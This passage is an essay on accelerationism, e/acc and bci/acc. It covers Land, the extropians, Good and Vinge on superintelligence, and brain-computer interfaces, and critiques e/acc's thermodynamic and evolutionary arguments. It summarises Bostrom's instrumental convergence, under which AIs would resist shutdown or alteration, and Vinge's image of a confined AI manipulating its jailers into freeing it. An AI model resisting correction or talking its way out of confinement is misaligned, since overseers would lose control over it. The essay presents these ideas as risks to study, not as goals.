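# Accelerationist arguments for AI and brain-computer interfaces, and the case for caution

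## Accelerationism, superintelligence and brain-computer interfaces before 2022

Accelerationism is the view that societies should speed up technological and economic change. Earlier accelerationists wanted to do this in order to transform or end the present social order. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), which began online in 2022, is more optimistic. Its supporters want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, with little regulation, because they expect people to benefit. In 2024, the engineer Trent McConaghy proposed an offshoot called bci/acc. He accepts that AI far more capable than people would be dangerous, and wants to accelerate brain-computer interfaces so that people can keep pace with it. Opponents of both think developers should slow down until they know how to control what they are building.

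Most of the ideas in this dispute are decades older than the dispute itself.

### Nick Land and the naming of accelerationism

In 1972, four years after the failed revolt of May 1968, the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari published *Anti-Oedipus*. They thought that earlier societies held desire and production in place with fixed codes of family, rank and custom, and that capitalism dissolves those codes, a process they called deterritorialisation. But as Noys (2014) explains their position in *Malign Velocities*, capitalism never completes this process, and it keeps pulling people back into the family and other old forms. For a revolutionary strategy, Deleuze and Guattari considered the advice that poor countries should withdraw from the world market, but leaned towards the opposite, which was to go further into the market and "accelerate the process", a phrase they took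 from Nietzsche. Noys reads them as hoping that this would make capitalism melt down.

Nick Land, an English philosopher at the University of Warwick, still favoured acceleration but lost interest in revolution. In 1995 he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a collective that mixed French theory with science fiction and club music. Land had written the year before that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future," and d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* begins its portrait of him with that line.

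The reasoning behind that line borrows from control engineering. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct a room's temperature when it drifts from the setting. Positive feedback amplifies the drift. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry stimulate each other without limit. For example, sales pay for better machines, and better machines open new markets. In this account, no outside purpose steers the circuit. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," Land wrote. On this view, people build the machines and run the firms only for as long as the process needs them to.

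Land's picture is striking, but his argument for it is weak. He offers no measurements of the supposed runaway. In 2013, the left-wing accelerationists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed keeping the technology but dropping capitalism. Land dismisses them because he holds that anything able to sustain acceleration must "by essence" be capital. That makes his thesis true by definition, so it can't settle whether, for instance, a state planning agency could drive technical change as fast as a market does.

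Noys, a British critic who opposed accelerationism, gave it its name. When he first read the Warwick group in the early 1990s, he called their outlook "Deleuzian Thatcherism". He introduced the term "accelerationism" in a 2010 book, and later realised he had come across it in Roger Zelazny's 1967 science fiction novel *Lord of Light*. In *The no-human future* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê stresses that this accelerationism is different from the violent far-right kind, whose followers commit terrorism to bring on social collapse and a white ethnostate. Lê also distinguishes Land from the technology investors, who expect the machines to serve people, whereas Land thought artificial superintelligence would show how little human intelligence counts for.

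### The extropians and the burden of proof

The extropians, an optimistic American movement of the 1990s and 2000s, hoped to overcome ageing, scarcity and the limits of the human mind through technology. In *The Proactionary Principle*, Max More, one of their leading thinkers, set out a rule for deciding when to restrict a new technology. He based it largely on discussions at a 2004 extropian summit, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil was a keynote participant.

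More was answering the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties contain. He quotes a strong version from 1999, under which a threat of harm justifies precautions even before science has established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity has to prove it safe. More argued that freedom to innovate is valuable, so whoever wants to restrict it should carry the burden of proof. In his view, regulators should count the benefits a ban would forgo as well as the harms it would prevent, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should consider restrictions only where a harm is both reasonably probable and severe, and keep those restrictions proportionate. He argued that if earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely, there would have been no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

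More's principle still allows regulation, letting people "weed as necessary". But it relies on the idea that people learn by acting, which works only if someone survives the mistake, so it is hard to apply to a technology that could kill everyone. More ranks threats that are certain above uncertain ones, which would give such a technology lower priority, and irreversible harms above temporary ones, which would give it higher priority. He also tells regulators to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, but that depends on how probable the disaster is, and most of the disagreement about AI is over that probability.

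### Superintelligence and existential risk

Some of the people who urged caution about AI came from the same circle. In September 1998, subscribers to the Extropians email list (1998) spent two weeks arguing about the prospect of machines smarter than people. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became two of the most influential advocates for caution, both wrote to the list in those years.

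Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly every cognitive task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive domain. The fear that machines might progress from AGI to superintelligence and then take charge is nearly as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records that Alan Turing expressed it in 1951.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could come to far surpass human intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still, leading to what Good called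 an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Both accelerationists and their critics can therefore cite him in support of their views.

The explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose that a machine of ability *I* improves itself at a rate proportional to *I* raised to some power *k*. If *k* is greater than 1, ability grows towards infinity within a finite time. If *k* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If *k* is less than 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the machine gets better at finding them, so progress continues but its percentage rate keeps falling.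 This simple model leaves out the chips, electricity and time for experiments that real machines would also need. But Good's argument establishes only that machines could improve themselves in a loop, and we need evidence to tell how fast they would improve.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous as "the Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought bans would fail, even if every government were terrified, because each advance brings such a great economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it ensures that someone else gets there first. He also doubted that the machine could be safely confined. He compared it to a person locked in their own house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the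 prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" for the jailers that happened to set the prisoner free. The paper contains much of the later case for racing, and it also lists human extinction among the possible outcomes.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a superintelligent machine could have harmful goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. Someone who believes in objective moral truths might object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them and act on them. Bostrom replied that a machine could be very good at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp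 moral truths.

He added a second claim, instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, an agent is usually more likely to achieve it if the agent continues to exist and keeps that goal. So agents with very different goals would have reason to resist being switched off or altered, even without malice.

These are claims about which minds are possible and what reasons they would have, and Bostrom qualified them. For example, a very simple system can't hold very complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Orthogonality also doesn't show that the AI systems companies build will have bad goals, only that intelligence won't necessarily bring good ones. Someone has to instill good goals, and this task is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people.

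For years, few people worked on alignment. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the purpose of their small Singularity Institute as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Money and recruits came with effective altruism, a movement that formed around 2010 among philosophers and donors who wanted to do the most good per dollar. At first they mostly compared charities, and those providing things like mosquito nets rated best.

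Effective altruists turned to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, by applying the same arithmetic to the future. In 2013 Bostrom used 10<sup>16</sup> as a cautious estimate of the number of lives still to come on Earth. On that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would save an expected 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or a hundred million, far more than handing out mosquito nets could. Critics reasonably distrust this calculation because it multiplies an enormous guess by a tiny probability that nobody can measure. But many effective altruists think the probability is not tiny. In 2020 Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next century at one in ten.

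### How a brain-computer interface works

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Neurons signal with pulses of voltage, called spikes, that each last about a thousandth of a second. To read spikes, a device needs a sensor close enough to detect them and a program that decodes them.

The position of the sensor affects both the quality of the signal and the medical risk. Electrodes on the scalp require no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal and each electrode records the combined activity of millions of neurons. Electrodes on the surface of the brain give a sharper signal, but a surgeon has to open the skull to place them. Fine electrodes that penetrate the cortex can pick out single neurons, but they carry a risk of bleeding and infection, and the scar tissue that forms around them can weaken the signal over the years.

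The program that interprets the signal is the decoder. Take a paralysed man who wants to move a cursor. During calibration he watches a cursor move and imagines moving it himself, while the computer counts how often each neuron fires in short slices of time. It then looks for the weights that best predict the movement from the firing rates. In the simplest kind of decoder the cursor's velocity is a weighted sum,

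*v* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*,

where each *r* is the firing rate of one neuron, each *w* its weight and *b* a constant. From then on the man thinks of moving and the cursor goes. Signals drift from day to day, so the computer has to refit the weights now and then. Newer decoders replace the sum with a neural network, but the procedure is much the same. Writing to the brain reverses the direction: the device passes small currents through electrodes to make neurons fire, as a cochlear implant does with the nerve that carries sound.

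Engineers compare these devices by bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between brain and machine, measured in bits per second. Choosing one of 32 equally likely keys conveys five bits, because 2<sup>5</sup> is 32. Someone who picks a key every two seconds without mistakes therefore transmits 2.5 bits per second.

Vinge was already measuring these links in bits per second in 1993. He wrote that a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients and might not need very precise placement. Tapping the optic nerve could give about a million bits per second, but would require a vast web of exactly placed electrodes and a detailed knowledge of how vision works. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones looked far harder still. He wondered whether it would have to be in place as the brain grew, and suggested experiments on animal embryos.

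### Merging with the machines

Vinge cared about bandwidth because he saw another way to reach superintelligence. If people could work closely enough with computers, the combination might count as superhuman, and it might arrive sooner than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He had hoped this approach would also be safer, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals could become "a rather sinister elite", and people have an evolved taste for deadly competition that a machine designed from scratch might lack.

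Kurzweil, who had fewer doubts, predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that microscopic robots in the bloodstream would link human brains to computers, that the machine part of our thinking would far exceed the biological part, and that this transformation would happen around 2045. He regarded the result as a continuation of humanity.

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016, the same year he warned that people might end up as house cats to superintelligent AI. He saw the problem as one of bandwidth, because people take in a lot of information through their eyes but get it out slowly, by talking or tapping at a phone. In 2019 Neuralink presented its first device, a set of flexible electrode threads that a robot would sew into the brain. The near-term aim was to help paralysed people, and the long-term aim was what Musk called symbiosis with AI.

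Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the strategic argument most plainly in *The Merge* (2017). He wrote that superhuman AI is coming unless humans destroy themselves first, and that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can. A merge would put everyone on one team, so he called it "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, humans may prove to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a larger one and then has no further role.

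Altman uses "merge" loosely, to cover both putting electrodes in the brain and becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the merge had already begun, with phones that direct their owners' behaviour. People could merge with AI in these looser ways and still lose control altogether. The version with electrodes offers some hope that human motives might survive inside the more powerful mind. Bostrom had considered a similar case, a digital mind copied from a human brain, and allowed that it might inherit human motives, but he warned that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

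## The founding argument of effective accelerationism, from physics and evolution (2022)

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began on Twitter at the end of May 2022, among four people posting as Beff Jezos, bayeslord, swarthy and creatine_cycle. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces creatine_cycle's 31 May tweet about having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys". The name is a play on effective altruism. On 1 June Jezos described e/acc as what you get when machine-learning engineers have had enough of technocrats who want to be the gatekeepers of AI. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, other users reacted with enthusiasm, criticism and confusion, and several asked what e/acc was.

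Swarthy published the first statement of the idea on 31 May, as a numbered list. In it, swarthy sets humanity the goal of preserving "the light of consciousness", a phrase from one of Elon Musk's tweets, and argues that technology and market forces, together called "technocapital", are gaining power and nobody can stop them. Swarthy concedes that better technology makes it easier to wipe out conscious life, but adds that stalling progress has risks too. Swarthy defines e/acc as a set of ideas and practices for making a "technocapital singularity" as likely as possible, so that consciousness can flourish. Much of this comes from Nick Land, though swarthy envisions a happier outcome.

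Jezos and bayeslord published the fuller argument, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. They described the bullet-point list as quickly put together, but it remains the movement's most detailed statement of its foundations. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian theoretical physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. His background helps to explain why the argument against regulating AI starts with thermodynamics.

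### The argument in six premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation, Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source tends to take on forms that absorb and dissipate that energy. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. Evolution is a special case, because more copies of an organism use up more energy.
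2. Intelligence is the same process working faster. It lets living things spot patterns that help them get resources, and at a large enough scale it becomes conscious.
3. Capitalism is a form of intelligence as well. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many agents, and competition steers resources to whichever of them are useful to civilisation as a whole.
4. Competition adapts better than central control. Regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system, and they suppress variance, which a population needs in order to adapt.
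5. Intelligence has no need to stay biological. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and to reach it consciousness will have to move into other materials.
6. People should follow the "will of the universe", which means helping bigger and smarter civilisations to find free energy and convert it to "utility at grander and grander scales".

This list starts with matter converting free energy to entropy and ends with civilisation converting free energy to utility. Physicists can measure entropy, but Jezos and bayeslord never define utility. A burning oil well produces a lot of entropy and does nobody any good. So even if the physics were right, the argument would still need a reason to think that entropy and utility increase together.

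### The Crooks relation and England's bound

Jezos and bayeslord derive their first premise from what they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No single theorem has that name, which combines the names of three related results. The relevant one is a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999.

Imagine filming billiard balls as they roll to a stop, then playing the film backwards. If the table had no friction, the backward film would show something as physically possible as the original. On real cloth, friction turns the motion of the balls into heat, and for the film to run backwards the atoms of the cloth would have to hand that heat back in one coordinated push. The Crooks relation gives the exact amount by which this is less likely. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, the paper on which e/acc's physics mainly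 rests, start from it. In slightly simpler notation, it is

*P*<sub>rev</sub> / *P*<sub>fwd</sub> = e<sup>−*Q*/*kT*</sup>.

*P*<sub>fwd</sub> is the probability that a system, starting from a given arrangement, follows a particular path. *P*<sub>rev</sub> is the probability that it retraces that path when it starts from the far end with every velocity reversed and any outside force running backwards. *Q* is the heat released into the surroundings along the forward path, *T* is the absolute temperature of those surroundings, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and e is about 2.718. If a path releases 10 *kT* of heat, the reverse path is about 22,000 (e<sup>10</sup>) times less likely. An ordinary billiard shot releases something like 10<sup>20</sup> *kT*, so nobody sees one happen in reverse.

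England wanted to apply this to life, where the interesting changes are things like one bacterium becoming two. Each of those descriptions covers an astronomical number of arrangements of atoms. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, a preprint of his best-known paper, imagines showing a microbiologist every possible arrangement of the flask and asking how many healthy bacteria it contains. Call the arrangements with one bacterium state I, and those with two state II. The bound that England published in 2013 then says, in the general form set out by Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*,

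Δ*S* ≥ ln [ *P*(I→II) / *P*(II→I) ],

where Δ*S* = *S*<sub>II</sub> − *S*<sub>I</sub> + ⟨*Q*⟩/*kT*.

*P*(I→II) is the probability that a system that starts in state I is in state II after a set time. *P*(II→I) is the probability of the reverse change in the same time, and ln is the natural logarithm. Δ*S* is the total entropy that the change produces, in units of *k*. It is the sum of the change in the system's own entropy, from *S*<sub>I</sub> to *S*<sub>II</sub>, and the entropy that the surroundings gain from the heat. ⟨*Q*⟩ is the average heat released over all the paths from I to II. Averaging Crooks's equation, which is exact for a single path, over all those paths gives England's inequality for the whole change, because an average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average.

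The inequality sets a minimum. If a flask is a million times more likely to go from I to II than to go back, the change must produce at least ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, units of entropy, but it could easily produce a billion.

For things that copy themselves, England replaced the two probabilities with rates. If *g* is the rate at which each replicator makes a copy and *δ* is the rate at which each one falls back into its ingredients, the bound becomes Δ*S* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*). Fast-growing, durable things therefore have to dissipate more. In the preprint, England applied this to an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour and has a half-life of about four years. He calculated that copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the copying reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts for about 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed would have to release at least 16,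 which is more than the reaction can supply. This result runs against e/acc, because the reaction can't happen with DNA for the very reason that it would have to dissipate more.

Kolchinsky thinks even the version for replicators fails. Suppose a molecule X turns an ingredient A into a second X. The exact reverse needs two Xs to meet, so it happens at a rate proportional to the square of their number, and there is no constant rate *δ* at which each X reverts. If we assume a constant rate anyway, the entropy needed per copy grows with the logarithm of the population, without limit. Real replicators usually decay into something other than their original ingredients, as RNA does when water breaks it up. This decay is a separate process, so no general law ties its speed to the energy used in copying.

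England had assumed that reverting to ingredients is slower than ordinary decay, which would preserve a weaker form of the bound. But Kolchinsky points out that, with enough of one by-product in the solution, experimenters have seen RNA revert at about a minute per unit of its chain, whereas ordinary decay takes about four years. The weaker bound does hold for bacteria, but it is not very informative. *E. coli* die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, which gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division. England estimates that a dividing bacterium actually produces 3.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> units, more than 40 billion times as much. Kolchinsky accepts the general inequality and objects only to using it as a law of growth and decay.

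### Whether dissipation makes a future more likely

The bigger problem for e/acc is that the inequality compares a change with its own reversal, whereas a claim about which futures are more likely has to compare different futures.

Suppose a system could end up in state II or state III within an hour. The chance of reaching II is one in a billion, and the chance of going back is one in 10<sup>30</sup>. For III, the chances are a half and a quarter. By England's bound, going to II has to produce at least ln(10<sup>21</sup>), or about 48, units of entropy, while going to III has to produce only ln 2, or about 0.7. The system is still 500 million times more likely to end up in III. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes the same distinction: paths that absorb work are more likely than their own reversals, but not necessarily more likely than completely different routes from the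 same starting point.

Perunov and colleagues did compare different futures, and this is where the word "exponentially" comes from. They derived, with some approximations,

ln [ *P*(I→II) / *P*(I→III) ] = Δln Ω + Δln *R* + ΔΨ − ΔΦ.

Each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III. Ω counts the arrangements that belong to an outcome, which favors disordered outcomes. *R* is the probability of returning from the outcome to the start along the reverse of the likely paths. It is higher for outcomes that are easy to reach, because a low barrier is easy to cross in either direction. Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, in units of *kT*, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from path to path.

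If everything but Ψ is held fixed, heat has a real and exponential effect on the odds, with each extra unit multiplying them by e. Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle that sits in the middle of three places in a row and can hop left or right over equal barriers. An outside force then raises and lowers the left barrier, along with the energy of the place behind it, so that the chance of hopping back stays the same from either side. If the barriers are 10 *kT* high and the left one dips by half, the particle is e<sup>5</sup>, or about 150, times as likely to hop left as right when the left barrier is lowest. A hop to the left at that moment releases 5 *kT* of heat, and a hop to the right releases none. Averaged over a whole cycle, the particle is about 27 times as likely to hop left.

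But everything else is rarely fixed. Perunov and colleagues say that the route with the highest average heat isn't the predicted one, because the heat may vary so much that Φ cancels the high average. Much of the heat in a driven system comes from cycles that return it to where it started. They also concede that finding the return probabilities takes complete knowledge of how fast every possible transition happens, which would be enough to simulate the whole system. They do predict that, other things being equal, a system tends to pass through arrangements that absorb energy reliably from their particular surroundings, much as a spring of the right stiffness responds most to a push of a certain frequency. They don't mention reproduction or natural selection in their argument, so it is a stretch to call evolution a special case of it.

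An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, accepts England's mathematics and examines what it predicts for larger systems. Sunlight that falls on a tree in a sealed plot of ground eventually becomes heat. If the tree dies, the sunlight falls on the soil instead and becomes heat at about the same rate. Likewise, Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates heat into space whether or not anything lives on it. Life changes how much light the surface reflects, so the comparison is rough, but that difference hardly makes life inevitable. Mercury, which has no life, is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, and takes in roughly the same total amount of solar energy.

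The essay argues that the theory doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, because it describes a system driven by an outside force, and nobody knows of anything outside the universe that drives it. If one counts entropy anyway, black holes hold almost all the entropy of the observable universe's contents. Supermassive black holes alone hold more than 10<sup>20</sup> times as much as all the stars. Maximising entropy would therefore mean throwing the Earth into a black hole. An e/acc supporter could answer that the relevant quantity is how fast a civilisation uses free energy, and that black holes don't seek out more of it. That rate is a reasonable thing to care about, but the equations don't favour increasing it.

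England has been more careful than his admirers. A comment on *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes him warning in 2015 that dissipative adaptation should by then seem "too simple an idea to be true", because the reality is more complicated than his account of it. Still, he argues in the journal Inference that descendants of the Crooks relation should play a part in explaining how life began. The physicist Brian Miller replies there that they have little to do with it. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still calls the idea a hypothesis and claims that the work a system absorbs "can" dominate the other factors.

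The papers e/acc relies on are from 2012 to 2015, so they don't discuss it. But England has objected when other people drew large conclusions from his work. When the thriller writer Dan Brown put him in a novel as a scientist whose discovery threatens religion, England, an observant Jew, protested in The Wall Street Journal. According to *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life* in the Jewish Review of Books, his complaint was that Brown had misunderstood what the research implies for religion.

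The next step in the argument, from life to intelligence, doesn't need thermodynamics. Jezos and bayeslord write that higher intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" because it helps a group to find and use resources. Sometimes it does, but whether evolution favors it depends on how many resources it uses up and on the surrounding environment. Bacteria have survived without brains for more than three billion years and still outweigh all animals combined, while intelligence like ours has appeared only once that we know of.

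### Fisher's theorem and the value of variance

The case for markets draws on evolutionary biology. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* states the theorem as follows: a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. It concludes that maintaining variance is the key to adapting.

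That is nearly right, but it leaves out two conditions. Fisher's theorem concerns the additive genetic variance, which is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the average effects of individual genes. Offspring inherit this part reliably. Variation that comes from luck, or from combinations of genes that sex breaks up, doesn't count. And the theorem gives only the change in average fitness that selection causes directly, with the environment held constant. For a population that reproduces in separate generations, it says

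Δ*w̄* = *V*<sub>A</sub> / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average fitness, *V*<sub>A</sub> the additive genetic variance in fitness, and Δ*w̄* the change in the average over one generation.

Suppose two types of bacteria are equally common and pass on their type unchanged. Each generation, one type only replaces itself, a growth factor of 1.0, and the other grows by 20%, a factor of 1.2. The average is 1.1, and since each type is 0.1 away from it, the variance is 0.01. Selection should therefore raise the average by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. After one generation, 100 of each type have become 100 and 120, so the faster type makes up 54.5% of the total and the average growth factor is 1.109, as predicted. The average keeps rising until the slower type has almost vanished. By then there is essentially no variance left, and no further improvement unless mutation produces a new type.

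Some of this carries over to economies. If firms try different methods and copy the ones that work, more variety gives them more to choose from, and a regulator who makes every firm use the same method will slow improvement. Jezos and bayeslord also argue that officials lack the information to steer an economy, that reports lose accuracy as they move up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top spreads to everything below. Friedrich Hayek made a similar case about knowledge in 1945, and the record of Soviet planning supports it. But most regulation isn't planning. A rule that a drug company must test a new drug before selling it, for example, still lets the company choose which drug to make.

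Fitness also means something narrower than value. In biology it is the number of surviving offspring, and for a firm the closest equivalent is growth. Under competition, a company can grow by making something people want, but also by selling cigarettes or by dumping its waste in a river at the expense of everyone downstream. Even in nature, average fitness can fall while selection works exactly as Fisher said, because an improvement in one organism may make life harder for the others. Fisher counted such effects as a deterioration of the environment and excluded them from his theorem.

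A more serious problem arises when failure is final. Suppose a risky strategy has a 5% chance of total ruin in every round and grows its holdings by 20% in each round it survives, while a cautious strategy grows its holdings by 10% and never fails. After 50 rounds, the cautious strategy has multiplied its stake by 117. The risky strategy has about an 8% chance of surviving that long (0.95^50), in which case it has multiplied its stake by 9,100. Its average result is therefore higher, at about 700 times the stake, even though it ends with nothing in 92 cases out of 100.

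This may be fine for a population of many separate gamblers. The survivors inherit everything, and anyone looking at them would conclude that boldness works. Biological evolution works like that, and so do startups. When one startup fails, its investors lose money but its competitors stay in business. It isn't fine if everybody shares in the failure. Suppose ten companies are developing a technology, and each has a 0.5% chance per round of causing a disaster that kills everyone. The chance of disaster per round is then 1 − 0.995<sup>10</sup>, or almost 5%. Adding competitors increases the variety, but also the chance that one of them kills everyone. Fisher's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it describes a population that still exists in the next generation.

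These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Most e/acc supporters would say the chance of AI killing everyone is close to zero, and some expect many AIs to keep one another in check. The calculation should also include Swarthy's point that stalling has its own risks. If those were larger than the risks of going ahead, going ahead would be the cautious choice. But praising variance can't show which risks are larger. The evolutionary case gets weaker as a final disaster for everyone becomes more probable, and e/acc and its opponents disagree about that probability.

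### From what is likely to what is good

Even if all the science were correct and the universe did favour larger civilisations that use more energy, it wouldn't follow that we should help. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. A conclusion about what is good needs at least one premise about what is good. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives the example of infant death, which was very common for most of history and which people rightly fought. A reader who commented under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the same point by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because her death is the will of the universe and her body will supply the ecosystem with nitrogen and phosphorus.

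One reply from supporters is that values evolve too. Cultures that value growth will outgrow the others, they argue, so in the long run people will hold values that promote growth. They may be right, but this is another prediction. If a cruel empire conquered its neighbours and taught their children to admire it, the conquest would still be wrong even though the prediction had come true.

Accelerationists can also supply the missing premise by saying that conscious life is good and there should be more of it. Swarthy's list starts this way, with the light of consciousness. I think this is the best version of e/acc, and plenty of its opponents would agree with the premise. But the argument then depends on that value judgement, and the thermodynamics adds little. Someone who wants more conscious life has to ask which policy is likely to produce it, and might well conclude that we should build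 AI slowly.

The remaining reply is that resistance is futile. Swarthy writes that nobody can stop technocapital, but a few lines later writes, in capital letters, that humans have agency right now and can affect when the turning point comes. It is hard to hold both views fully. The LessWrong essay points out that someone who falls out of an aeroplane doesn't get to choose whether to obey gravity. If the outcome were certain, nobody would need a movement to promote it, and a government could try to delay it without doing any harm.

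The two claims can be reconciled if the direction is fixed but the timing and who gets there first are still open. swarthy does say that the first people to control AI will have immense influence over the future, which would give people a reason to race. But this is a claim about competition between companies and countries, and whether it is true does not depend on the theory of dissipative adaptation. Those companies and countries could also agree to go more slowly, unless someone can show that such agreements always fail.

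### Successors without bodies, or without consciousness

E/acc's attitude to the human species has alarmed people most. Transhumanists such as the extropians want to improve human beings, but Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that parts of the movement, Jezos included, are post-humanist. They compare insisting on the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that we would never have existed if each of our ancestor species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots.

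That last comparison is weaker than it looks. Our ancestors lived out their lives and had children, and their descendants came to look different over many thousands of generations. An AI that took over within a few decades would displace living people who want to stay alive. Someone could object to that without minding at all what our descendants look like in a million years.

Jezos does have a serious argument about the longer run. If pleasure and suffering matter equally wherever they occur, it is hard to see why they should matter more in a brain made of cells than in software. Many effective altruists accept something like this about animals, and a good number would happily live on as software themselves. That makes it hard for them to object to a future of digital minds merely because it is digital, though they can still object that nobody has made sure those minds would have lives worth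 living. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, those minds might have goals that leave no room for happiness, their own or anyone else's. People who are attached to humanity in particular have a simpler objection. They want their children and their culture to continue, and don't regard a galaxy full of happy digital minds as a replacement.

Yudkowsky has said that he and Jezos don't seem to disagree about which actions lead to which outcomes, only about whether the outcomes are good. Defenders of Jezos think this is unfair, since he plainly cares about consciousness and expects it to spread. Many people who liked the e/acc label wanted something milder. Know Your Meme records an October 2022 tweet by a user called growing_daniel, who had met an e/acc supporter at a meetup and was unimpressed by what he took to be the movement's goal, which was to let robots murder us and explore the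 galaxy without us. In March 2023 the musician Grimes suggested "aligned acceleration", which would speed everything up while putting far more effort into alignment.

So a lot depends on whether the successors would be conscious. Jezos and bayeslord expect they would be, because they think consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a large enough scale. They also write that there is "no need to worry" about unconscious "zombie" intelligence, because it would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. They give no evidence that consciousness appears with scale, and they don't say what the disadvantage is.

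Philosophers use the word zombie for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience. Such a zombie couldn't be at a disadvantage, because selection acts on what a thing does, and it does everything a conscious being does. If Jezos and bayeslord just mean an AI with no experiences, which may behave differently from us, the question is open. In their favour, evolution produced consciousness in at least one very intelligent species, which suggests that it was useful or came along with something useful. But evolution was working with neurons and had to build on whatever was already there. Engineers don't have to copy its solutions. For example, airliners don't need to flap their wings like birds.

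Perhaps any system that can plan, model itself and talk about its own states is conscious. It is equally possible that experience uses resources without being necessary, and that competition would eliminate it. We have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so a civilisation of AIs could lose it, or never have had it, without any outward sign. Swarthy's list gives humanity the goal of keeping the light of consciousness on, and by that standard such a civilisation would be a complete failure, however much energy it used.

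## The argument from growth and the cost of delay (2023)

In 2023 e/acc won over investors and programmers with an argument about growth, and few people became accelerationists because of statistical physics. Accelerationists argued that technology has ended most of the misery people used to live in, but that it has advanced too slowly since the 1970s, and that people die each year whom better AI would have saved.

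### How e/acc reached a wide public

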